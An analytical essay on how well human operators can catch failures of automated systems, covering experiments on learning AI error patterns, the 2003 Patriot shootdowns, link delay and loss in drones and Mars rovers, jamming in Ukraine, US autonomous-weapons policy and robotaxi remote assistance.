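Random errors hurt workers' choices most when they occurred both inside and outside the error group. In some games, Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 percent of the objects in the group and no others. Workers improved with practice, and by the end nearly all of them were choosing correctly. In another game, Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the objects in the group and 15 percent of all the others, and the share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to half. This game is much harder because any single error might be a fluke, whereas errors that occur only within the group are all reliable clues to what the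 group is.

The payoffs may explain part of this result. With these rewards, accepting a recommendation is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time. Outside the error group, Marvin was right 85 percent of the time, so accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors outside that group. Workers therefore had much less to gain from learning the pattern, and some may not have tried.

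In other ways the game was easier than real supervision. Workers found out immediately whether each decision was right, and their override button never failed. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably made learning look easier than it was. Real operators also see far fewer failures. Someone who spends 1,500 hours a year supervising a machine that fails once every 1,000 hours will see one or two failures a year, so learning even a simple boundary from experience could take decades.

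Training could speed this up, but its content matters. In an experiment described in *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. The experimenters told some participants what the assistant did and others how it worked. Those who were told how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. People can evidently understand how a system works without knowing when to distrust it, and understanding it may even make them trust it more.

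People can also learn cues that work only for some errors. Han (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that users got better with practice at judging machine translations, especially if they knew some of the original language. They relied mainly on surface signs of error. These signs help when a bad translation sounds garbled, but probably much less when it is fluent and wrong.

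### Experts and their software

Professional knowledge doesn't always protect people from a bad recommendation. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) studied airline dispatchers and pilots who used an experimental program to reroute flights around bad weather. In one version, users proposed routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer recommended a route at the outset. In a scenario where that recommendation was poor, people who saw it at the outset were more likely to choose a poor route.

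The early recommendation seems to have changed how these experts assessed the whole situation, including the alternatives. This is a problem for any safety case that relies on an expert to catch the machine's mistakes, because the machine's output can influence the judgment meant to check it. Asking people to form their own view first might help, but it takes time and reduces the labor the automation was meant to save.

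The broadest evidence on human-AI teams comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner on decision tasks and when the AI alone was more accurate than the person, but better than either partner when the person alone was more accurate.

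This suggests that adding a person to a very accurate machine can lower accuracy, because the person overrides good decisions as well as bad ones. In the fuller accident formula, such harm counts toward h. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy over many ordinary decisions, which can't show whether a safety operator would prevent a disaster. An operator who prevented one might be worth having even if they made ordinary decisions slightly worse.

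### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The Army had been warned about Patriot's limits. The psychologist John Hawley, who worked on Patriot studies from the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this early work found the system's automatic mode too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little friendly traffic to confuse with the enemy. Patriot worked much closer to the ground, in crowded, ambiguous airspace. The Army initially told units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after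 using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

Late on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew members.

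A person had made this decision. According to Scharre, the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each shot. But the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and they had little independent information to help them question the computer. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification systems that might have recognized the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

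This failure could have been predicted. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. The Army knew about this weakness but didn't cover it in operator training, which left operators with a false model of the system. Designers expected operators to "take care of" whatever the machine could not handle, but paid little attention to what that would be or whether people could do it.

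After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted to review each shot before firing, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. On April 2, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the display. The officer directing the battalion's units ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley's 2017 account suggests that the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the nearby aircraft instead.

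Human-factors researchers call this an automation surprise. The machine followed its settings but did something the operator did not expect. The officer either did not know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure. The new precaution had made this error possible by changing what "ready" meant. It was intended to give people more control, but it also added another combination of settings for them to understand.

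These incidents are weak evidence about learned or adaptive machines, since Patriot followed programmed rules. But if operators can be surprised by fixed rules whose flaws had already shown up in testing, they will probably find it harder to anticipate behavior that the designers themselves can't fully describe.

The reliability of Patriot crews is also hard to judge from the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot units engaged all nine, eight successfully and one probably successfully, and none caused damage. If the two friendly aircraft are included, 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

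Neither figure gives R, the operators' rescue rate. To calculate R, investigators would need to know how often the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft and a crew rightly held fire, but the public accounts don't include that number. If it was 18, crews caught 90 percent of the dangerous errors, and if it was zero, they caught none.

The crews also had some reason to trust the system, because a crew that doubted every warning might have saved the Tornado but let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, but considered this poorly suited to a war with a few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley also thinks high automation is necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because people could not keep up.

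The Army later taught operators to question Patriot's classifications and trained them on incidents like those of 2003, which should help them recognize the failures the Army now knows about. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. During the 2003 campaign, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, which in effect removed them from the rest of the campaign. A few surprising failures can thus deprive operators of a machine that works well most of the time.

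### Catching an error without understanding the machine

Operators can sometimes succeed without knowing how a machine fails, if they know enough about the world. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches, according to Scharre.

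Petrov knew what a real attack would look like, and the reported one did not fit, so he could doubt the warning without knowing about the clouds. Designers can support this kind of check by giving operators information that doesn't come from the machine they are supervising. The Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked such information, and the Ministry of Defence's inquiry thought that a better view of the wider operation would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

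But Petrov is one person, and people remember the case because it went well. Another officer might have reported an attack. The check also works only if the machine's error looks implausible to the operator. A false report of several hundred missiles, rather than five, might have convinced him.

### Doesn't a more capable machine need less rescuing?

There is a good argument that this matters less as machines improve. A more capable system can handle more situations that its designers did not foresee, and Scharre calls more intelligent systems one potential solution to brittleness. If a machine rarely fails, it may not matter much that its operator can't predict those failures.

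The outcome depends on how far R falls as the machine improves, as it does with the loss of skill and attention that Bainbridge described. Suppose an old machine fails 10 times per 1,000 hours and operators rescue 90 percent of its failures. A more capable replacement fails once per 1,000 hours, but its failures are so unfamiliar that operators rescue 30 percent of them.

| | Old machine | New machine |
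|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 10 | 1 |
| Share that operators rescue | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Unrescued failures per 1,000 hours | 1 | 0.7 |
| Unrescued failures predicted if analysts assume 90 percent | 1 | 0.1 |

The new machine is safer, so the argument holds in this case. But a tenfold improvement in the machine has reduced unrescued failures by only 30 percent. An analyst who assumed the old rescue rate still applied would predict one-seventh of the true number. A regulator relying on that prediction could approve the machine even if the true figure, 0.7, was far above the acceptable limit.

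The result would be reversed if operators had rescued 99 percent of the old machine's failures, leaving only 0.1 unrescued failures per 1,000 hours. Switching to the new machine would then increase the rate of unrescued failures sevenfold, although the machine itself had improved just as much.

Operators who rescue a share R of failures reduce accidents by a factor of 1/(1 − R), which is 10 when R is 90 percent and 100 when it is 99 percent. If the machine's failures fall by more than this factor, the new system will be safer even if operators rescue nothing, provided that its failures are no more harmful and that operators don't cause more accidents of their own. If failures fall by less, a large enough drop in R can cancel the benefit. More autonomy is therefore less risky where operators were never very good at catching failures, as with bored drivers watching a self-driving car. It is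 riskier in fields such as airline flying, where crews handle nearly all ordinary malfunctions well.

The 30 percent figure is invented, and R does not have to fall at all. A more capable machine might detect that it can't handle a situation and request help early, which would make rescue easier. But this requires accurate confidence estimates as well as accurate answers, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other. The image-recognition networks that labelled static as animals did so with almost complete confidence. Larwood and colleagues note that AI systems routinely lack techniques for reporting uncertainty properly.

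The harm from each failure can also change. Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every identical copy. Conventional software can also fail this way. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, the onboard computers of all eight shut down. A fleet whose systems rarely fail but all fail at once is harder to rescue than one whose systems fail separately.

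The argument for capability is probably right about many systems, and keeping a brittle machine just because its operators know its faults would be a mistake. But developers who want to claim both that the new machine is better and that operators will rescue it as often as they rescued the old one need to test the new machine and its operators together.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a count of every dangerous failure in successive versions of the same system, including failures that operators caught. Many organizations record interventions instead, which can be misleading. If interventions fall by half after an update, the machine may be failing half as often, or operators may be missing more of its failures. Investigators could tell these apart by reviewing a random sample of operating time in which nobody intervened.

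The same problem affects AI software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands on a person's behalf. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are presumably harmless, so approving this many is not necessarily careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users could approve 93 percent of requests and still catch every dangerous one, or catch none. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned when the agent needs watching,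 and so supervise it better with fewer approvals. To find out, researchers would have to measure how many harmful actions each group stops.

Experimenters can measure R more directly by planting failures in a simulator. They could use both familiar and new kinds of failure and have the same operators supervise the old and new versions. If operators still catch the familiar failures but miss the new ones, the new ones are harder to recognize. If they miss more of both, the operators themselves have probably changed, perhaps by losing vigilance or skill. Running the test right after an update and again some months later would show how quickly people relearn the boundary.

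A large fall in R would show up quickly. If operators still rescued 90 percent of failures, the chance that they would rescue five or fewer out of ten would be about 1 in 600. If the rate had dropped to 30 percent, that chance would be about 95 percent. Smaller changes take much more data to detect. To have a good chance of distinguishing 90 percent from 80 percent, researchers would need about 200 failures of each version. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the new version would have to run for 200,000 hours, and developers may well have updated it again by then.

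Experiments that vary the pattern of errors while holding accuracy constant would also help. Bansal and colleagues showed that teams can perform differently with systems that are equally accurate, but their workers were sorting imaginary objects for a few cents each. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Until there is more, a developer choosing between two equally accurate systems has good reason to prefer the one whose failures are easier to describe to an operator.

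## What happens when the link to the operator is slow, broken or jammed?

Even an operator who knows how a machine tends to fail needs a connection to intervene. A slow link delays both pictures and commands, and an intermittent one drops out and comes back. If the link is lost completely, the vehicle has to carry on, stop or crash without further help. Each condition needs its own remedy, since a faster radio, for example, shortens the delay but may do nothing against a jammer.

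Remote operators are at a disadvantage even when the link is perfect. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) notes that airline pilots make errors fairly often but quickly correct most of them, and that distance from the aircraft may make correcting them harder. A remote pilot can't smell smoke or feel the airframe shake in a storm, and may not know that the aircraft has flown into hail.

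### Steering with a delay

People steer by watching what their last movement did and correcting it. When the link is slow, an operator turns the wheel, sees nothing happen, turns it further, and the vehicle then swings too far. Correcting that swing can cause another one in the opposite direction.

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) delayed the signal by up to about three seconds while volunteers used a simple remote manipulator. The volunteers made one movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next, instead of steering continuously. This "move-and-wait" strategy kept their work accurate but made it slow.

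The extra time is fairly predictable. A task that takes T₀ seconds without a delay and involves N waits will take about T₀ + N × d seconds when the round-trip delay is d seconds. A 12-second task with six waits takes 15 seconds when the delay is half a second and 30 seconds when it is three seconds.

But move-and-wait only works if the machine can safely hold still during each wait, as a robot arm usually can but a car in traffic can't. In *Teleoperation* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues had 28 people drive remotely in a simulator and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. A car at 30 mph travels about 4 meters in that time.

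Aircraft have a similar problem near the ground. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometers, which takes 0.24 seconds. Sending a command and receiving the picture that shows its effect therefore takes almost half a second. With processing, the total delay for the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones was often one to two seconds. This is tolerable in cruise, when the autopilot keeps the aircraft steady, but dangerous in a manual landing. For years, the Air Force therefore stationed crews near the runway to handle takeoff and landing by direct radio, while a distant crew flew the rest of the mission.

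This solution requires one crew to hand the aircraft to another in flight. Shively and colleagues describe handovers as a time of particular risk, when the new crew may misunderstand the aircraft's settings or the two crews may fail to coordinate. Automatic landing avoids both the delay and the handover, but somebody has to decide what happens if it goes wrong.

Delay matters much less when the operator only gives advice. An extra 0.3 seconds makes little difference to a decision that takes ten seconds, so the fraction-of-a-second delays that robotaxi companies report are less of a problem for remote assistance than they would be for remote driving.

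### Mars rovers

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. With a 20-minute round trip, the task with six waits would take two hours. NASA's rover teams therefore send instructions in advance rather than steering, usually in a batch for one Martian day. The rover carries them out and reports back.

Within a batch, the rover can do much of its own driving. Verma, Maimone and colleagues reported in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) that automatic navigation covered 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometers Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. When the rover meets something it can't handle, it can stop and wait for people to study its pictures.

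Operators can manage Mars rovers despite the signal delay because planners can predict it from planetary orbits and because a rover can usually stop safely. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals, so NASA stops sending commands for about two weeks. The rovers stay put and carry out limited, preloaded work during that time, whereas few aircraft on Earth could survive an outage even a tenth as long.

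Stopping is not always safe, even on Mars. NASA permanently lost contact with the solar-powered rover Opportunity in June 2018, when a dust storm blocked its sunlight. During a landing, a spacecraft cannot stop at all. In 2021, Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and its signals took about eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the descent was over before controllers learned it had begun. The operators' rescue rate, R, was therefore zero for that phase, and NASA's engineers designed the landing system knowing this.

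The engineers who built Ingenuity, a small helicopter that traveled with Perseverance, also had to plan for failures it would face without help from an operator. On its sixth flight, in May 2021, a single lost camera image caused the helicopter to label later images with the wrong times. Its navigation software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth. It still landed safely within about five meters of its target. NASA attributed this partly to the generous stability margin engineers had given it and to their decision to have it ignore the camera in the last phase of landing. These general safeguards against bad sensor data were enough, even though nobody had foreseen this particular fault.

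These missions show the value of knowing when help will be unavailable, because designers can then prepare for it. Designers who assume that an operator will usually be there may prepare too little. The missions don't show that operators of drones or cars could manage as well with a poor link, because a Mars team can spend hours on a decision and the rover has no other traffic to avoid.

### Contact that comes and goes

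Engineers often describe a link by its availability, the share of time it works, but this figure doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Suppose two links are each down 10 percent of the time. One drops out for one second 360 times an hour, and the other for six minutes once an hour. An operator who has 15 seconds to deal with a failure loses only a second or two of that time with the first link, but with the second can do nothing about most failures that begin during the outage. A safety analyst therefore needs to compare the lengths of the outages with the time available for a rescue.

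Intermittent contact also adds work. Shively and colleagues list managing the link as a task on top of flying the aircraft. The pilot has to know the link's current state, anticipate how it will change along the route, and diagnose problems. When contact returns, the pilot also has to work out what the aircraft has been doing. This is much like the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris found in people who had relied on full automation, except that the information was never available to the remote pilot.

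Late commands can be dangerous too. If a network delivers "turn left" five seconds late, the vehicle may have already passed the junction. Engineers can prevent this by giving each command an expiry time, after which the vehicle discards it.

A vehicle needs less contact if operators send it goals instead of individual movements. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested robots that people could either steer with a joypad or send to a point on a map. Operators who could switch between these methods navigated better than those limited to steering. In a simulation, performance improved further when the software could switch too, and operators did better on a second task that competed for their attention. But with a real robot, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. The researchers weren't studying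 bad connections, so their results only indirectly support sending goals when the link is poor.

Operators may also avoid the automatic functions that would help them. Chiou and colleagues point out that the robots sent into the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 had autonomous capabilities, but their operators did not trust them and steered the robots entirely by hand. This caution was understandable in a wrecked reactor building, but it made the robots completely dependent on their links to the operators.

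### What an aircraft does when the link drops

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, it follows a plan that somebody loaded earlier. Plans differ between models, but a typical one has five steps, any of which can be wrong if the situation has changed:

1. Wait. The aircraft holds its course or circles, because many outages end quickly. If it is flying toward a jammer or a mountain, holding course makes matters worse.

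2. Climb. Greater height may restore a line of sight to the antenna and keep the aircraft clear of hills. It may also put the aircraft in the path of other traffic, into icy cloud or within view of enemy radar. A small drone under a bridge will hit the bridge.

3. Return. The aircraft flies to a preset point, often its launch site. But the ship that launched it may have moved, or a headwind may have left too little battery for the trip. If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the aircraft may not be able to find its way. In a war, a returning drone can reveal where its crew is.

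4. Land. If the link is still down, the aircraft lands automatically. Another aircraft may be on the runway by then, or a field that was empty in the morning may be full of people.

5. Terminate. If the aircraft can't land safely, it ends the flight deliberately, for instance by crashing in an area that planners chose because it was empty. Someone may have entered the area since. The step is also irreversible, and the link might have come back a minute later.

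Better presets can reduce these risks but not remove them, because each risk comes from a change that happens after someone loads the plan. Operators can update the plan during the flight, for example by choosing a new return route when a storm develops. Much of what they do to help the aircraft survive a lost link therefore happens before the link is lost, and a safety case that credits them should check that they have time for this work.

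A big advantage of a fixed plan over a more flexible response is that other people can know it in advance. Shively and colleagues say that if the link is interrupted, an aircraft must keep flying as its pilot and air traffic control expect. In the United States, a drone can signal a lost link by broadcasting transponder code 7400, and controllers who know its plan can clear other traffic out of the way. A more autonomous aircraft might choose a better route, but controllers would have to guess which one.

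Two crashes show how hard it can be to decide when the lost-link plan should start. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB found that one console had frozen and the pilot had switched to another without first matching its lever positions. One lever was set to shut off the engine's fuel. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and cut the link to trigger the lost-link plan. The plan called for a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without engine power. The aircraft glided below the antenna's line of sight, and the crew could not regain contact.

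In August 2021, the ground workstation for a Global Hawk surveillance drone froze 14 hours into a flight, according to Marchbank's *The unseen hand*. The aircraft had a preset plan to return to Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The pilot did not cut the link, and the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed north of the base. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have descended normally and approached the runway properly if the pilot had cut the link.

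In both cases, a console failed while the radio link still worked, so the aircraft stayed connected to people who could not properly control it. Cutting the link would probably have saved the Global Hawk, but at Nogales, cutting it took away the crew's chance to find the fault and restart the engine. Cutting the link when the console freezes is therefore a good rule only if the aircraft is otherwise working properly, and a pilot with a frozen or unfamiliar display may not be able to tell.

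A preset plan can also fail to run. In August 2010, an uncrewed US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from returning as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

A lost-link plan is still worth having, because an aircraft without one would be worse off in nearly every outage. The Defense Science Board was probably right in 2012 to call automatic return a proven capability that the military used too little. But these cases count against treating a lost-link plan as equivalent to an operator, because the plan can't detect when its assumptions have become false.

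### When help and the link fail together

A safety analyst might estimate how often an aircraft will need its operator's help while the link is down by multiplying the probabilities of the two events. If the aircraft needs help on 2 percent of missions, the link is down 10 percent of the time, and the two are independent, both happen on 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 percent of missions.

Jamming can disrupt the aircraft's navigation and cut off its operator at the same time. If the link is down in 80 percent of the cases where the aircraft needs help, the figure becomes 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6 percent, which is eight times higher. The table shows the results for 10,000 missions if operators rescue 90 percent of the aircraft they can reach and none of the others.

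| | Independent | Jamming causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with the link down | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missions where the aircraft needs help | 200 | 200 |
| Needs help, but the link is down | 20 | 160 |
| Rescued | 162 | 36 |
| Not rescued | 38 | 164 |
| R | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The first two rows are identical, so an organization that records link outages and emergencies separately can't tell which column applies to it. To find out, it has to record whether the link was working each time the aircraft needed help. Peacetime records may point to the first column even if the second would apply in a war.

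Correlation also changes which improvements are worth buying. If better training raises the operators' success rate from 90 to 99 percent when they have a link, the number of missions not rescued falls from 38 to about 22 in the independent case, but only from 164 to about 160 in the jamming case. A better radio might not help either. In the jamming case, 840 of the 1,000 outages happen when the aircraft needs no help. A radio that halved only those 840 would raise the link's availability from 90 to about 94 percent but would not rescue any more aircraft.

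Causes other than jamming can also break the link just when the drone needs help. A mountain can create turbulence and block the signal, and an electrical fault can disable both a flight computer and a transmitter. The correlation can also be negative. The link may be worst over empty ocean, where a drone seldom needs help, and multiplying the two probabilities would then overstate the risk. But an enemy has an obvious reason to cut the link when the operator needs it most, so independence is a particularly poor assumption in war.

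### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested remote control under jamming on a large scale. Both sides have relied heavily on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. The radio link tends to fail near the target, partly because troops put jammers on the vehicles and positions they want to protect. Hills, trees and buildings also block more of the signal as the drone descends. The pilot therefore often loses the video in the last few seconds, when accurate steering matters most.

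Published success rates vary, and they measure different things. Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the Royal United Services Institute, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill. Jajcay (2025), a former member of a drone team, counted the team's sorties and reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that the drone hit its intended target and exploded on 43 percent of them. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent when the count included missions the team had to call off before launch.

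Jamming explains only part of these failures. Pilots also miss, batteries run out, and cheap components break. The figures show that having a person steer by radio was an unreliable way to hit a target, but they don't measure how often the link fails.

One response has been to replace the radio with an optical fiber that the drone unwinds behind it. The fiber carries commands one way and video the other. Radio jammers can't affect it, hills don't block it, and the drone gives off no control signal for the enemy to detect. But the spool adds weight, limits range and makes sharp maneuvers difficult, and the fiber can snag or break. A failed communication cable also forced operators at Fukushima to abandon a robot called Quince inside a reactor building in October 2011.

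With automatic terminal guidance, a drone doesn't need the link for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the success rate at 10 to 20 percent with manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. At those rates, a unit would need an average of between one and two drones per hit, instead of five to ten.

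These numbers are impressive, but they don't come from a controlled trial. Units may have saved the more expensive guided drones for better pilots or easier targets. The manual baseline is also low. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent would be less than double the 43 percent that Jajcay counted. Terminal guidance probably helps a good deal, since it addresses a known cause of failure, but its exact benefit is uncertain.

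Some weapons may need the operator even less. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian operators chose the final targets when they attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, but their drones could adjust course and strike after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U, which first appeared in February 2025, can operate without a radio link. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. These reports don't show how often the weapons do this correctly, and both armies have reasons to exaggerate.

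The 2015 working group expected intermittent contact to weaken reliance on operators, and the record of radio-controlled drones in Ukraine supports this. But drones controlled over fiber-optic cable have also become popular there, and they keep a person in continuous control until impact, even in some of the most heavily jammed airspace in the world. A hostile environment therefore doesn't always force designers to choose autonomy, at least over distances that a cable can cover.

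Hit rates are also a poor guide to safety. When a jammed FPV drone falls in a field, usually only the drone is lost. It is much worse if a guided drone loses its target behind smoke and locks onto an ambulance, and a pilot without a link can't call off the attack. Investigators would need to count wrong targets as well as hits to judge that risk.

### What US policy requires of weapons that lose contact

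US rules on this are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which divides weapons according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it.

Under the first version, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform with degraded or lost communications was not to select and engage any target that an authorized person had not already selected. The 2023 version drops this explicit rule and covers the same situation through several more general requirements.

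A weapon must complete its attack within limits of time, area and other conditions that match what commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. But a drone that loses contact while pursuing a target its operator selected may continue as long as it stays within those limits.

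The definitions cover much of what the old rule covered. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, even if a person selects every target while the link works. Under the 2023 version, such a drone generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The 2012 version also allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard categories, so dropping the explicit rule may have little practical effect. However, program managers now have to work out a requirement that the 2012 version stated explicitly.

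Some defensive weapons don't need this approval, and for them the link has become more important. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that its exemption applied only if people were in the same place as the weapon and could shut it down by hand. The new version lets operators supervise such weapons over a network, including weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It still defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene before it causes unacceptable damage, including when it malfunctions, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. A weapon that kept firing after its only link failed would be hard to fit within that definition, but the directive doesn't say outright that the weapon must stop firing.

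The directive also allows some risk of unintended attacks. The Pentagon defines minimizing failures as reducing such attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A military could reduce the risk further by having every weapon abort as soon as it lost contact, but an enemy could then defeat those weapons with a jammer. The Pentagon might prefer general limits to a single rule for that reason.

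The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides manually by laser or wire. An FPV drone that a pilot steers through an optical fiber all the way to impact would probably be exempt too. If engineers added software that tracked a target after the fiber broke, the drone would probably become a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's testing requirements would apply.

These requirements may soon change, if they have not already. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

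Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether a lone tank nearby still belongs to the group the commander selected. An operator with a working link could look at the video and decide. Without that link, the drones have to follow whatever rule their designers chose. If the rule is to break off the attack, the enemy can defeat the swarm by scattering, and if it is to search the area for tanks, the drones may attack one that nobody selected.

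## Can a few remote staff support a large fleet?

Robotaxi companies need each remote worker to support many cars, which is only possible if few cars need help at the same time. If all the workers are busy, a car gets no help even with a perfect connection. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many cars run by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, to request help within a few hours, and some stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

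### Advice instead of driving

In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the car's software stays in control and a distant person only advises it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't watch particular cars. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an available agent replies. The software can use or reject the advice, and the agent moves on to the next request. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle.

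Other companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's staff cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that if a truck's request goes unanswered, it should make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla, replying to the same inquiry, writes that its staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the cars.

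Remote assistance avoids the problem Uber's test driver had in Tempe, because nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours. But the software now has to detect when it needs help. If it misclassifies an object with high confidence, it sends no request, so remote agents catch none of these failures, however many agents are available. Waymo says its requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions, which the software must do by itself.

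### How many machines can one person support?

Robotics researchers call this number "fan-out" and estimate it with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without help, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it. If each machine runs for 10 minutes between one-minute interactions, an operator can help 10 others in the meantime and so support 11 in total. If heavy snow cuts the neglect time to 2 minutes, the same operator, working just as fast, can support only 3, which leaves the other 8 without support.

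In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The company says only that its agents answer within seconds on average. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 would require a neglect time of 21 minutes (42 × 30 seconds). Each car could then need help nearly three times an hour without overloading the agents. The staffing figures are therefore compatible with cars that need help often or hardly ever, so they can't establish how autonomous the cars are.

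The formula also assumes that requests arrive only when an agent is free. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait even when the agents have enough time on average. Sharing agents across the fleet makes waits much less common. If requests arrive at random and one agent working alone is busy half the time, about half of the requests have to wait. If ten equally busy agents share a queue, only about 4 percent do, because all ten are seldom busy at once.

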